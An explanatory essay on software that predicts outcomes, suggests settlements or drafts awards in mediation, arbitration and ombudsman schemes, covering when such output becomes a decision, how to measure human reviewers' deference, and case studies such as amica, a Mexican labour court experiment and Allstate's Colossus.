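# AI in mediation and arbitration: when a recommendation becomes a decision, and what human oversight then requires

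## Mediation, arbitration and the software used in them

Mediation and arbitration are the two best-known ways of ending a legal dispute without a court judgment. In mediation, a neutral person, the mediator, helps the parties reach their own agreement. In arbitration, the parties choose a private judge, the arbitrator, and give that person the power to decide. Ombudsman and consumer schemes fall between the two, with an official who investigates a complaint and recommends or orders a remedy. Lawyers call all these methods alternative dispute resolution, or ADR. Some ADR software now predicts how a case would end, other programs propose a settlement amount, and a few draft the arbitrator's decision.

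In a hypothetical small construction dispute, a subcontractor claims 60,000 dollars for unpaid work. The contractor admits owing 20,000 but disputes the other 40,000, which is for extra work it believes nobody ordered. The effect that a software-generated figure can have on the two firms depends on the procedure they are using.

### Mediation and the mediator's proposal

The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a 2018 United Nations treaty, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution" on the parties. In a UN lecture on the treaty, Morris-Sharma contrasts this with arbitration, where the third party does impose a decision. A mediator in the construction case can carry offers between the sides and ask each of them awkward questions, but cannot order the contractor to pay anything. If the talks fail, the subcontractor still has its whole claim.

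A mediated agreement binds the parties because they signed it. The Singapore Convention adds a way to enforce international commercial settlements. According to UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, a party presents the signed settlement to the competent authority of a member state, with evidence that it came from mediation.

Mediators have argued for thirty years about how much they should say on the merits. In 1994 the law professor Leonard Riskin classified them on a grid by whether they facilitate or evaluate and whether they treat the problem narrowly or broadly. A facilitative mediator helps the parties communicate and leaves the content to them. Such a mediator might ask the contractor whether it wants this subcontractor on its next site. An evaluative mediator advises the parties on suitable terms based on the law or trade customs, and might tell the contractor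 that 45,000 would be a sensible settlement and that an arbitrator would probably find that its site manager ordered the extra work.

Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love replied that "evaluative mediation" is an oxymoron, since judging the case is what adjudicators do and it leaves the parties less free to work out or reject solutions themselves. Riskin answered that usage determines meaning, and that it was too late to tell people whom everyone regards as mediators that they are not. Stulberg (1997), in *Facilitative Versus Evaluative Mediator Orientations*, reports both positions, along with a third from experienced practitioners, who said that they both facilitate and evaluate, sometimes within one mediation. He thinks that Riskin's grid misdescribes what mediators do. He also objects that if the only test of an evaluative mediator is whether the parties accepted the figure, then a mediator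 who bullied them into accepting it did a good job. The same objection applies to a software company that reports only how often parties accept its program's figures.

Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, finds the two labels very misleading and notes that Riskin came to criticise the framework, though many mediators and trainers still use it. The distinction is easier to apply to software than to people. A program that puts a value on the subcontractor's claim is evaluating, however gently the mediator behaves.

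Even mediators who avoid evaluation sometimes suggest a settlement figure at the very end, when the parties have reached an impasse. This is called a mediator's proposal. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *SDNY Mediator Tip Sheet* (2022), written for mediators at the federal trial court in Manhattan, sets out the steps. The mediator first asks whether both parties are willing to receive a proposal, then sends each the same terms. If, for example, the subcontractor will not go below 50,000 and the contractor will not go above 35,000, the mediator might propose 42,000. Each party answers in confidence. If both accept, they have a deal. If either refuses, the mediator tells them only that there is no deal, so that neither loses its earlier bargaining position. The secrecy is imperfect because, as Advocate Magazine's *Mediator settlement proposals* points out, when there are only two parties,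 one that accepted will know that the other refused.

The committee insists that the 42,000 is the mediator's estimate of where the case might settle now, not an assessment of what the case is worth. *Understanding and Presenting a Mediator's Proposal*, from JAMS, a large American provider of mediators and arbitrators, likewise calls such a figure an estimate of where resolution may lie and "not a verdict on the case". Clients often take it as a verdict anyway. The committee warns that even experienced attorneys may pass the proposal on as "the mediator thinks you should settle for $x", and it advises mediators to explain the difference before anyone agrees to receive a figure.

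It also treats the proposal as a last resort, even though the proposal is not binding. When a mediator names a sum, the work of finding a settlement moves from the parties to the mediator. If a party refuses the sum, the mediator may no longer look neutral and so usually withdraws.

### Arbitration, the award and the courts

Arbitration rests on consent too, but the parties give it at the start, usually in a clause of their contract, and cannot withdraw it because they dislike how the case is going. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law that UNCITRAL adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. It lets the parties decide how many arbitrators there will be and how to appoint them. If they do not, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If anyone fails to make an appointment, a court makes it. The arbitrators, together called the tribunal, must treat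 the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case.

They must also decide by rules of law and the terms of the contract. They may decide by their own sense of fairness only if the parties have expressly allowed it. So the tribunal in the construction case cannot award 42,000 merely because that would end the dispute. It has to determine whether the contractor ordered the extra work and, if so, how much is due under the contract.

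The arbitrators put their decision, the award, in writing, give their reasons unless the parties have agreed to do without them, and sign it. On a panel of three, two signatures are enough if the award explains why the third is missing. If the parties settle during the arbitration, they can ask the tribunal to record their terms as an award, which has the same status and effect as any other. A sum that someone first proposed as a suggestion can therefore come before the courts as an award.

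The losing party can resist an award in two ways. It can ask a court in the country where the arbitration had its legal seat to set aside (annul) the award, but must do so within three months of receiving it. Or it can wait until the winner goes to court for payment in a country where the loser has assets, and ask that court to refuse enforcement. The grounds are nearly the same for both, and the Model Law takes them from the New York Convention of 1958, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards.

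The grounds for challenging an award are limited to a closed list. The losing party may prove that the arbitration agreement was invalid or that a party lacked the capacity to make it, that the losing party did not get proper notice or could not present its case, that the award covers matters nobody submitted to the tribunal, or that the tribunal's composition or procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. The court may also act on its own initiative if the law does not allow the subject to be arbitrated or if the award conflicts with public policy. UNCITRAL's secretariat explains that the public policy ground covers serious departures from fundamental notions of procedural justice. If the tribunal could repair the defect, a court hearing an application to set aside the award can pause the case and let the tribunal try.

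Under the Model Law, a mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for setting aside an award. The tribunal can correct arithmetic and typing errors, and in some commodity trades the parties agree in advance to an appeal before a second tribunal. National laws that depart from the Model Law can allow broader review. Otherwise, a contractor whom the tribunal wrongly orders to pay 60,000 has to pay it. The parties accepted that risk with a particular arbitrator in mind, which is one reason the law restricts what an arbitrator may delegate.

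### Ombudsman and consumer schemes

Consumer disputes are often too small for arbitration in this form, and the schemes that handle them have different rules about when an outcome is binding. In Britain the Financial Ombudsman Service hears complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its *How we resolve complaints* describes two stages. First, a case handler reads what both sides have sent in and recommends an outcome, with reasons. The recommendation is not binding, but if both sides accept it the complaint is over, and most cases end there. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman reviews the whole case afresh and issues a final decision, sometimes after a provisional one that both sides can comment on.

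The consumer, but not the firm, can then choose whether to accept the decision. Under the regulator's rule (FCA, *DISP 3.6 Determination by the Ombudsman*), the decision becomes final and binding on both parties if the consumer accepts it in time. With a few exceptions, not responding counts as rejection, and a rejected decision binds neither party. Nobody can appeal simply because they think the ombudsman was wrong. A court can review whether the decision was rational and the process fair, which resembles courts' limited power to review arbitration awards. If the ombudsman thinks the firm should pay more than the legal limit on compensation, the excess is again only a recommendation.

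Other schemes bind businesses through membership. *Are the Ombudsman's decisions binding*, from FHIO, a British ombudsman for furniture and home improvements, tells businesses that by joining they agreed to be bound by any decision the consumer accepts. The decision does not bind the consumer, although a consumer who accepts an offer through the process gives up the rest of that claim. Such a decision is a determination, meaning an outcome that binds at least one party whether or not that party accepts it. An arbitral award is also a determination, but the case handler's recommendation is not.

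The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/11/EU* (2025) confirms that EU member states may require traders to take part in consumer ADR, as long as both sides can still go to court. Having to take part is a lighter burden than having to obey the outcome. The people who run a procedure must know the field of consumer disputes and have a general understanding of law. EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* (2026) adds that in cross-border cases they must also have a general understanding of which country's law applies.

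### What the software produces

Programs in this field produce three kinds of output. One is a prediction of what a judge or arbitrator would do with the case. The American Arbitration Association and its international centre (together, the AAA-ICDR) offer a prediction in the form of a simulated decision. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), their Resolution Simulator works from a single party's papers, binds nobody, and is meant to help lawyers see the weak points of a case before they file it. The simulator can assess the other side's defence only from what that party has supplied.

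A settlement suggestion is an outcome or amount that a tool proposes, and it binds the parties only if they accept it. It serves the same purpose as a mediator's proposal, but it may come much earlier in the talks, and a program can send it to the parties with no mediator present.

A draft award is a proposed arbitral decision, with reasons, that a machine writes for a human arbitrator to review and sign. The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator writes such drafts in small construction cases. The draft has no force until the arbitrator signs it.

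It is easy to treat these as three names for one number. Suppose that everything in the construction case turns on whether the site manager ordered the extra work, and that a program puts the subcontractor's chance of proving it at 60 per cent. The average result is then

20,000 + 0.6 × 40,000 = 44,000 dollars.

A tribunal would award 60,000 dollars if it found that the manager gave the order and 20,000 if it did not, so a draft award has to use one of those figures, not the predicted average of 44,000. Now suppose that each firm would spend an unrecoverable 8,000 on the arbitration. The subcontractor can expect to keep 44,000 − 8,000 = 36,000, and the contractor can expect to pay 44,000 + 8,000 = 52,000. If both believe the prediction and neither minds the risk, any settlement between 36,000 and 52,000 leaves both better off than arbitrating. The prediction doesn't determine which amount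 in that range to suggest, so whoever designs a settlement tool has to decide how it chooses. Suggesting 50,000 instead of 38,000 would shift 12,000 dollars from the contractor to the subcontractor.

Two kinds of technology produce these outputs. The older is a statistical model trained on past cases. Its developers collect decided disputes and record the result of each, along with features such as the sum claimed or whether there was a written order. Training adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's estimates come close to the recorded results. The model then uses the features of a new case to produce a numerical estimate of the result. One advantage is that developers can test the model by holding back some decided cases and comparing its estimates with the outcomes. But the model cannot use information that nobody recorded, and it reproduces the habits of past decision-makers.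 It also learns only from disputes that somebody decided, which may differ from those that the parties settled.

Developers train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next fragment of a passage, then train it further to follow instructions. Given the contract, the invoices and both sides' statements, it can summarise them, list the points in dispute and write reasons for a decision. It needs no fixed list of features, so it can also process a site diary or an angry email. It will supply a figure if someone asks for one, but it generates that figure as text, and its accuracy is unknown unless somebody has tested the system on decided cases. It can state a false fact or cite a case that does not exist as fluently as it states a true one. The reasons it writes do not reliably show how it arrived at the figure. Developers can combine a statistical model for the number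 with a language model for the words.

### Advice or result

Suppose that a language model misses the page of the site diary on which the manager orders the extra work, and so arrives at 20,000 dollars. If that figure is a settlement suggestion, the subcontractor can refuse it, losing only some time, and show the page to an arbitrator. This freedom to refuse offers little protection to a party that mistakes the suggestion for a verdict. If the figure is in a draft award and the arbitrator signs without noticing the mistake, the subcontractor loses 40,000 dollars, and an overlooked page of evidence is not in itself a ground on which a court can set the award aside. The safeguard in that case is the arbitrator's own reading of the file before signing, because afterwards there may be nobody with the power to correct the mistake.

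## When a suggestion becomes a decision

An arbitrator can sign a machine's draft award after studying the whole file or after glancing at the last page, and the signed award looks the same either way. Whether the machine only made a suggestion depends on what counts as deciding, for which there are at least four tests. Under the signature test, whoever signs the outcome has decided it. Under the acceptance test, an output is a decision if it binds somebody who has not accepted it. Under the difference test, the tool decided if the outcome would have been different without it. Under the opportunity test, the human decided only if they had the time, information, authority and incentive to depart from what the tool proposed.

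### The fourth party and the levels of automation

Writers on online dispute resolution encountered this problem well before language models existed. The two sides of a dispute are the first and second parties, and the mediator or arbitrator is the third. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin added technology as a "fourth party" in their 2001 book *Online Dispute Resolution*, which was the first book on the subject, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2017). In 1999, they ran a pilot project for the auction site eBay that handled two hundred disputes in two weeks. By 2010, eBay claimed to be handling sixty million disputes a year.

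In his 2011 chapter *ODR*, Ethan Katsh observed that the fourth party still mainly helped the human neutral by making communication faster or possible at a distance. He thought its capacity to process information was less developed, and he expected that as this capacity grew, the fourth party would "encroach on the role of the third party neutral". He quoted colleagues who pointed out that an optimisation program can use confidential information that the parties would never give each other and might not entrust even to a mediator. But a party that cannot see what the other side entered cannot easily check the figure the program produces.

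Engineers describe how far a computer has taken over a decision with a ten-level scale that dates from the late 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. A settlement suggestion is at level 4, and a draft award that waits for the arbitrator's signature is at about level 5. The same draft would move to level 6 if it took effect whenever the arbitrator did nothing.

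A single automation rating for a whole system can still be misleading. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each to a different level. A program that only summarises the file for an arbitrator is low on the scale for choosing but may be high for analysing. If its summary of the construction dispute left out the crucial page of the site diary, the subcontractor could lose the same 40,000 dollars as from a faulty draft award, even though the program had proposed no outcome.

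### Where the four tests disagree

The signature test is the easiest to apply, and arbitration statutes rely on it, since an award is what the arbitrators sign. It also makes clear to the parties whom to hold answerable. But software doesn't sign anything, so under this test a fourth party never decides a case, even when an arbitrator signs its draft without reading it.

UNCTAD's *E-Commerce and Development Report 2003* (2003), from the UN's trade and development body, uses something close to the acceptance test to separate arbitration from mediation. The test can give a different result for each party. The British furniture ombudsman's decision, for example, is a determination for the trader but only an offer to the consumer. The test is less helpful with draft awards, because it treats an unsigned draft as a suggestion even if the arbitrator always signs.

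Much of the case for looking at steps before the final decision comes from Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They examined Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made by software alone, and argued that an automated step early in a process can rule out some results before the human at the end sees anything. Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review of the paper in Jotwell gives the example of software that infers how much a customer is willing to pay. If a human then uses that inference to decide on the customer's insurance or credit, the protection against automated decisions falls away because a human made the final decision. Similarly, if a program ranks possible settlement terms and shows a mediator the top three, an option ranked fourth, such as payment by instalments, may never come up.

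The difference test covers this, but it also covers too many other cases. A legal database that turns up a forgotten precedent may change the result of an arbitration, but an arbitrator who reads the precedent and finds it persuasive has still decided the case. The test also misses some cases it should cover. Suppose an arbitrator signs a draft without reading it, and the draft happens to match what she would have concluded after a week's work. The tool didn't change the outcome, but the losing party never got the human judgment it had agreed to. The EU's highest court has adopted a standard between these tests, under which a score can itself be a decision if the person acting on it "draws strongly" on it.

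Data protection regulators mostly use versions of the opportunity test. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reports that EU guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adds independence to these requirements in its *Human review*. SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* reports that the ICO's advice to organisations also mentions incentives. These are easy to overlook in arbitration, where an arbitrator on a low fixed fee has full authority to reject a draft but very little incentive to spend two unpaid days checking whether she should.

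A procedure can also give people a real human review in most cases and none in the rest, which is another of Binns and Veale's complications. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes this in recruitment. Employers told the regulator that hiring managers reviewed the software's scores and selected candidates themselves, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers prioritised the highest scorers. They were unlikely to look at lower scorers' scores or responses, which they rubber-stamped or left alone. An ombudsman scheme that sorted complaints by their predicted chance of success could likewise have good average figures for human review even though people with low-scoring complaints got none.

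The opportunity test is weak because people don't always use their opportunities. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) gives two reasons. One is automation bias, where reviewers believe the system rests on maths and data and stop using their own judgment. The other is that reviewers can't understand the output, so they accept it without challenge. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on government decisions, describes the result as officials partly abdicating their own discretion. Neither problem is visible in a scheme's rules, so someone has to look at what the human reviewers do.

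### Measuring deference when the answer is yes or no

The obvious figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human changes the outcome the machine proposed. Suppose an arbitrator decides 100 cases that each depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a site manager ordered extra work. She sees the machine's answer in every case and departs from it in 4, so her override rate is 4 per cent. She may be following the machine blindly, or she may be giving the same answers she would have reached without it.

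To find out which, one needs her rate of agreement with the machine when she decides unaided (A0) as well as her rate of agreement when she sees its output (A1). Say that A0 is 80 per cent and A1 is 96 per cent. Alone, she would have differed from the machine in 20 of the 100 cases. With its answer in front of her she differs in 4, so she has gone over to the machine in 16 of those 20. This proportion is the switching share:

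switching share = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0) = (0.96 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.80.

The same override rate is compatible with very different behaviour:

| Agreement unaided (A0) | Agreement when shown the output (A1) | Override rate | Switching share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 80% | 96% | 4% | 80% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 92% |

A low override rate therefore doesn't prove deference or, even in the top row, that the tool is good. An arbitrator and a model trained on past awards may agree because they tend to make the same mistakes.

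The formula assumes that seeing the output never turns agreement into disagreement. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, make the same assumption in their model of judges who use risk scores. Each judge has a default decision, which they would make without the tool. The judge keeps that decision if the tool recommends it, and otherwise switches to the recommendation with a probability that Raji and Liu call responsiveness. If that probability is s on average, then A1 = A0 + s(1 − A0), and solving for s gives the switching share.

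This assumption may not hold for real people. An arbitrator who distrusts the machine, or who reads its weak reasons for the answer she was leaning towards, might decide the other way. Suppose she did this in 4 of the 80 cases in which she would have agreed with the machine. Those 4 cases would account for all her overrides, so she must have switched to the machine's answer in all 20 of the others, and her true switching share would be 100 per cent. The formula therefore gives too low a figure when the assumption fails, and 80 per cent is best read as a minimum.

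To observe both A0 and A1 in the same case, a researcher must ask the arbitrator for her answer before showing her the machine's, and committing herself first may change how she responds. The alternative is to compare groups of similar cases. Raji and Liu discuss an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score in even-numbered cases only. They object that the judge's responsiveness may depend on how often the score appears. In the simplest version of their model, a judge ignores the tool until she has seen it in more than a certain fraction of her cases, and from then on always follows it. If that fraction were 60 per cent, a trial that showed the output in half the cases would find a switching share of zero, but the share would be 100 per cent once the tool appeared in every case. An arbitral institution that tested a drafting tool on a few of its cases could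 therefore be badly wrong about how arbitrators would respond once they saw it more often.

In their model, judges also become less responsive to the tool as they see more of its errors. This check is probably weaker in arbitration, because an arbitrator seldom learns that an award was wrong, whereas a criminal judge may hear that somebody she released has been arrested again.

A high switching share is not in itself bad. When the arbitrator and the machine differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. If the machine was right in 12 of the 16 cases where she switched, she decided 8 more cases correctly than she would have alone. If it was right in only 4, she decided 8 fewer correctly. Switching is also not always deference, if deference means moving towards an output because a machine produced it. She may have switched because the draft pointed her to a page she had missed. One way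 to separate the two would be to give some arbitrators the same draft and tell them that a junior colleague wrote it.

### Measuring deference in amounts

Many disputes are about how much, and there an arbitrator can move part of the way. Psychologists who study how people take advice use a measure called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose an arbitrator estimates the cost of repairing a defective roof at 40,000 dollars, then sees a program's estimate of 60,000 and awards 55,000. Her weight on advice is (55,000 − 40,000) / (60,000 − 40,000) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The measure is undefined if the two estimates are equal, because the denominator is then zero. An average can also hide how individual arbitrators behaved, since a mean weight of 0.5 could come from arbitrators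 who all chose the midpoint or from a group in which half ignored the program and half copied it.

Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how good the two estimates are. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combined estimate gives the program a weight equal to the variance of the arbitrator's errors divided by the sum of her variance and the program's. A weight of 0.75 is then correct if her variance is three times the program's, so that her typical error is about 1.7 times as large. If she is the better estimator, 0.75 is far too high. An institution can't know whether the weight is too high unless it has tested the program on decided cases.

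The measure also requires the arbitrator's own initial estimate. If she sees the program's figure of 60,000 before forming one, the measure can't be calculated, and the figure may have pulled her first estimate upwards without her noticing, an effect called anchoring. Whoever runs the procedure can detect anchoring only by comparing her estimate with those of arbitrators who never saw the program's figure.

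### Four hard cases

The acceptance and opportunity tests work better together than alone. The acceptance test identifies the last person who can refuse the machine's outcome, usually a party in mediation and the arbitrator in arbitration. The opportunity test can then establish whether that person had a real opportunity to refuse it. In some arrangements, even both tests together give no clear answer.

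A draft that becomes final if nobody objects within fourteen days can bind the parties without anyone signing it. Whoever writes the rules chooses whether silence counts as acceptance. At the Financial Ombudsman Service, a consumer who doesn't respond has usually rejected the decision. If silence counts as acceptance, a party that never opened the email loses its case. The process for disputed internet domain names shows how much the default matters, though human panels decide those cases. UNCTAD describes the process as non-binding arbitration, yet when a panel orders the transfer of a name, the registrar carries out the order unless the holder starts a court case within ten business days. A fourteen-day draft is best treated as a determination unless the rules ensure that the parties have received it and that an objection, without reasons or a fee, takes the case to a human who starts afresh.

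The opposite difficulty arises when a mediator passes off the machine's figure as their own. The parties sign the settlement and either of them could have refused, so under both the signature and acceptance tests the figure is a suggestion and the settlement is the parties' own decision. But they make that decision on a false premise, because they think the figure reflects the mediator's years of experience with disputes like theirs. If they ask why it is 45,000 and not 38,000, they may get reasons that the mediator thought of afterwards. The weights also multiply along the chain. If the mediator gives the machine's figure a weight of 0.75 and the contractor gives the mediator's figure a weight of 0.5, the machine's figure has a weight of 0.375 in the contractor's final estimate of the case's value, and the contractor doesn't know a machine was involved. Disclosing the machine's role would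 fix most of this.

The third arrangement is a recommendation with a costs penalty for refusing it. In the construction dispute the subcontractor, with its 60 per cent chance of winning, could expect to keep 36,000 dollars by arbitrating, and the contractor could expect to pay 52,000. Suppose one firm accepts the machine's figure and the other refuses it. If the award is no better for the refusing firm than the figure, that firm must also pay the other's 8,000 dollars in costs. The subcontractor's expected result from refusing falls to 36,000 − 0.4 × 8,000 = 32,800 dollars. The contractor's expected bill rises to 52,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 56,800 dollars. Each firm now has reason to accept a figure it would otherwise have turned down.

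At this size the penalty puts pressure on a party, but one with good evidence can still afford to refuse. If the penalty were 40,000, the subcontractor could expect only 36,000 − 0.4 × 40,000 = 20,000 from refusing, which is what the contractor already admits owing. It would be legally free to refuse but would have almost no incentive to. The acceptance test gives the same result for both penalties, because the figure never binds anyone who rejects it. The incentive part of the opportunity test distinguishes them, but only by degree, with no obvious line. A small firm that couldn't survive one bad result would have no real choice at a much lower penalty than a large firm would.

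Finally, two parties might sign an agreement to accept whatever figure the machine later produces. That figure is a determination, because it binds even a party that objects to it. No human has the authority to change it, which makes this the clearest case of a machine deciding. Parties to arbitration also consent in advance, but they entrust the dispute to a person, who can notice that a page is missing and ask for it. Parties who want the speed with less risk could agree that the figure binds them only between limits, say 30,000 and 50,000 dollars, with any figure outside that range moved to the nearer limit. A program that missed the site diary and produced 20,000 would then cost the subcontractor 30,000 instead of 40,000.

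Advance consent is weakest when one side wrote the contract. UNCTAD noted in 2003 that most European jurisdictions were likely to treat a standard term committing a consumer to arbitration as unfair, so the clause might bind the business but leave the consumer free to choose whether to arbitrate. American courts usually enforced such clauses unless they were unconscionable, for instance because the fees would have kept the consumer from bringing a claim. A machine could remove the objection about fees by making the procedure almost free, but the consumer would still be committed to a figure that no human had the power to change.

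## Tools that suggest settlements, and how parties and mediators respond

The simplest settlement software also relies on advance consent, but each party keeps some control over the figure. In blind bidding, the two sides agree on a rule, and then each enters an amount that the other can't see. Suppose the rule is that a case settles at the midpoint if the gap between the two amounts is no more than 30 per cent of the demand. If the claimant demands 10,000 dollars and the other side offers 8,000, the gap is 20 per cent of the demand, so the case settles for 9,000. If the offer is 6,000, the gap is 40 per cent, and the program reports only that there is no deal.

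This simple algorithm uses no training data and makes no predictions. Because neither party can refuse the 9,000 dollars afterwards, each has in effect agreed to a range. A claimant who enters 10,000 has agreed to take as little as 8,500, the midpoint if the offer is 7,000. If she can't accept less than 9,000, she should enter about 10,600.

Exaggerating further is a gamble. If the offer were 8,000, a demand of 11,400 would still lead to a settlement of 9,700. But if the offer were 7,500, that demand would prevent a deal, whereas a demand of 10,000 would lead to a settlement of 8,750.

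Secret bids let both sides make concessions without looking weak, but they give neither side any information about the case. If a claimant thinks her injury is worth $30,000 and a court would award $10,000, she will probably keep entering figures that produce no deal. Other tools show the parties how similar cases ended, with the aim of changing what they expect.

### Suggestions from past cases

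The Australian service amica suggests how separating couples might divide their property. According to Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets*, it takes into account the couple's assets and circumstances, the agreements that similar couples commonly reach, and how courts generally handle such disputes. The couple can accept the suggested split or agree on a different one. According to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica*, the service can then put their agreement in writing or turn it into an application for consent orders. Amica is meant for couples who are on fairly good terms and have simple affairs.

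The agreements similar couples reach may differ from what a court would order. If spouses who stayed at home with children commonly settle for less than a court would give them, a suggestion based on those agreements will repeat the shortfall. If many couples then adopt the suggested split and the operator later updates the tool with their agreements, the tool will increasingly learn from its own suggestions.

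The service is still running. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica secures funding to continue growth* (2025) reports that it has federal funding under a programme that lasts until 2030. In *Low-cost online tool ‘amica’ assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, reports more than 17,000 matters so far. AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* gives an estimate of more than 80 million Australian dollars saved in legal and court fees. These figures measure use, but they don't show how many couples adopted the suggested division or how many would have chosen the same one without it.

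A newer version, amicaone, needs only one partner. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia describes it as free, and it suggests a division without asking for information that would identify the user. Like the AAA-ICDR's Resolution Simulator, it works from one side's account. Someone who forgets or leaves out a partner's pension could start the first conversation with a percentage the partner has had no chance to question.

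*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) lists similar tools in India and Brazil. India's SAMA predicts outcomes from case data and suggests resolutions, and Brazil's +Acordo applies preset parameters to the details of a claim. The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer instead asked each person about their position and priorities and looked for points on which they might agree, so its recommendations depended less on how other people's cases had ended.

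### Predictions in a Mexican labour court

*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports the most informative evidence on how parties respond to a prediction, from a field experiment in the Mexico City Labor Court, where dismissed workers sue their former employers for severance pay. About 55 per cent of the court's cases settled, compared with 80 to 90 per cent in higher-income countries. Cases that went to judgment took years, and more than half of the workers who won could not collect anything.

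The researchers built a calculator from the files of 2,158 concluded cases, and a later version used 5,005. They used facts available on the day a worker sues, such as pay, hours, years in the job, the items claimed and whether the worker's lawyer is private or public. They fitted several kinds of statistical model to 70 per cent of the cases and kept the ones that best predicted the other 30 per cent. For a new case, the calculator estimated how much the worker would collect and the probability of each of five outcomes: settlement, a dropped claim, expiry through inactivity, a judgment with no payment and a judgment with some payment.

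Research staff gave the parties a one-page printout and spent about five minutes explaining it. They said the figures were statistical approximations from past cases, and they gave no legal advice. The parties could then negotiate with the help of a court conciliator. A control group received no prediction. Sadka and colleagues tried this first in cases at any stage, then at first hearings only, and finally with dismissed workers who had come to the court for information but had not yet sued.

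| Group | Settled without a prediction | Increase with a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at any stage | 6% | about 5 points |
| Cases at any stage, worker present | 19% | 15.5 points |
| First hearings | 16% | 3.9 points |
| First hearings, worker present | 27% | 14.1 points |
| Workers who had not yet sued | 39% | 6.4 points |

The figures for court cases cover settlements on the day of the hearing, and those for workers who had not yet sued cover settlements within two months. The 3.9-point increase at first hearings is not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient test. The difference the worker's presence made is clearer when the researchers pool the two sets of court cases. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Sadka and colleagues (2024) say that the predictions nearly doubled settlement rates.

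When the worker was absent, the prediction had almost no effect. Workers attended only 18 per cent of the hearings, while the lawyers were almost always there. If the lawyers had passed the printout on to the workers, more cases should have settled over the following weeks or months. The researchers checked the court's records 42 months later, when almost 90 per cent of the cases had ended, and still found no effect where the worker had been absent. Where the worker had been present, the increase in settlements had shrunk only from 13 percentage points to 11, so most of the extra settlements were in cases that would otherwise not have settled at all.

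Lawyers had reasons not to pass the prediction on to workers. Private lawyers typically charged a filing fee of about 100 dollars and took 30 per cent of anything the worker recovered. The median lawyer in the survey had more than 30 cases in progress, so a win in one could offset a loss in another. A worker had only one case and had recently lost her job, so she might prefer a modest sum now to a larger one that might never arrive, while her lawyer preferred to wait. Consistent with this, the prediction raised the settlement rate by 19 percentage points when the worker was present and had a private lawyer. It had no significant effect among workers with public lawyers, who were paid a fixed wage, but that group was much smaller.

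Attendance wasn't random, so the workers who came may have been those who were ready to settle. To check, the researchers used the court's random assignment of hearing times, since workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings. Adjusting for attendance this way hardly changed the result. The researchers also gave some parties a leaflet that advertised the court's conciliators but contained no prediction. The leaflet had no effect on settlements, so the attention of research staff alone doesn't explain the increase.

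The experiment suggests that in mediation it matters who receives the figure. A mediation centre that sent predictions only to the lawyers might conclude that the parties ignored them, when the parties had never seen them.

### Colossus and the insurance adjuster

In Mexico, neutral researchers gave predictions to both sides, but when insurers use software to value claims, only the insurer sees the result. The best-documented program is Colossus, which American insurers license to value injuries, mostly from car accidents. Allstate, a large car insurer, adopted it in the mid-1990s, and in 2009 a group of state regulators began to examine how the company used it. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces their findings and the resulting agreement.

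An insurance adjuster, the employee who investigates and negotiates a claim, enters the details of the injury, treatment and prognosis into the Colossus program. Colossus uses about 600 injury profiles and 10,000 rules to assign the injury severity points. It then uses a curve to convert the points into a dollar range for general damages, such as pain and suffering. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages and any share of the blame by hand, and the program adds or subtracts them.

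The curve comes from Allstate's own recent settlements. Every 12 to 18 months, the company divides the total it paid on a sample of claims by the total Colossus recommended for them. It aims for a ratio close to 1.00, with no more than half of the claims settling above the recommendation. But a ratio of 1.00 can mean either that the program predicts settlements accurately or that adjusters are following its recommendations. Suppose adjusters using their own judgment would settle a certain injury for $10,000, and Colossus recommends $8,000. If they all hold out for $8,000 and the claimants give in, the ratio is 1.00 and the company has no reason to change the curve.

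The regulators found that Allstate settled over 90 per cent of Colossus claims within what the company called the evaluation range. An experienced employee, the evaluation consultant, sets that range after reviewing the file and talking to the adjuster, so the 90 per cent shows how closely adjusters kept to a colleague's range rather than how far they deferred to the software. To measure how far the consultants followed Colossus, the regulators would have needed to compare its figures with valuations the consultants made before seeing them. The findings contain no such comparison.

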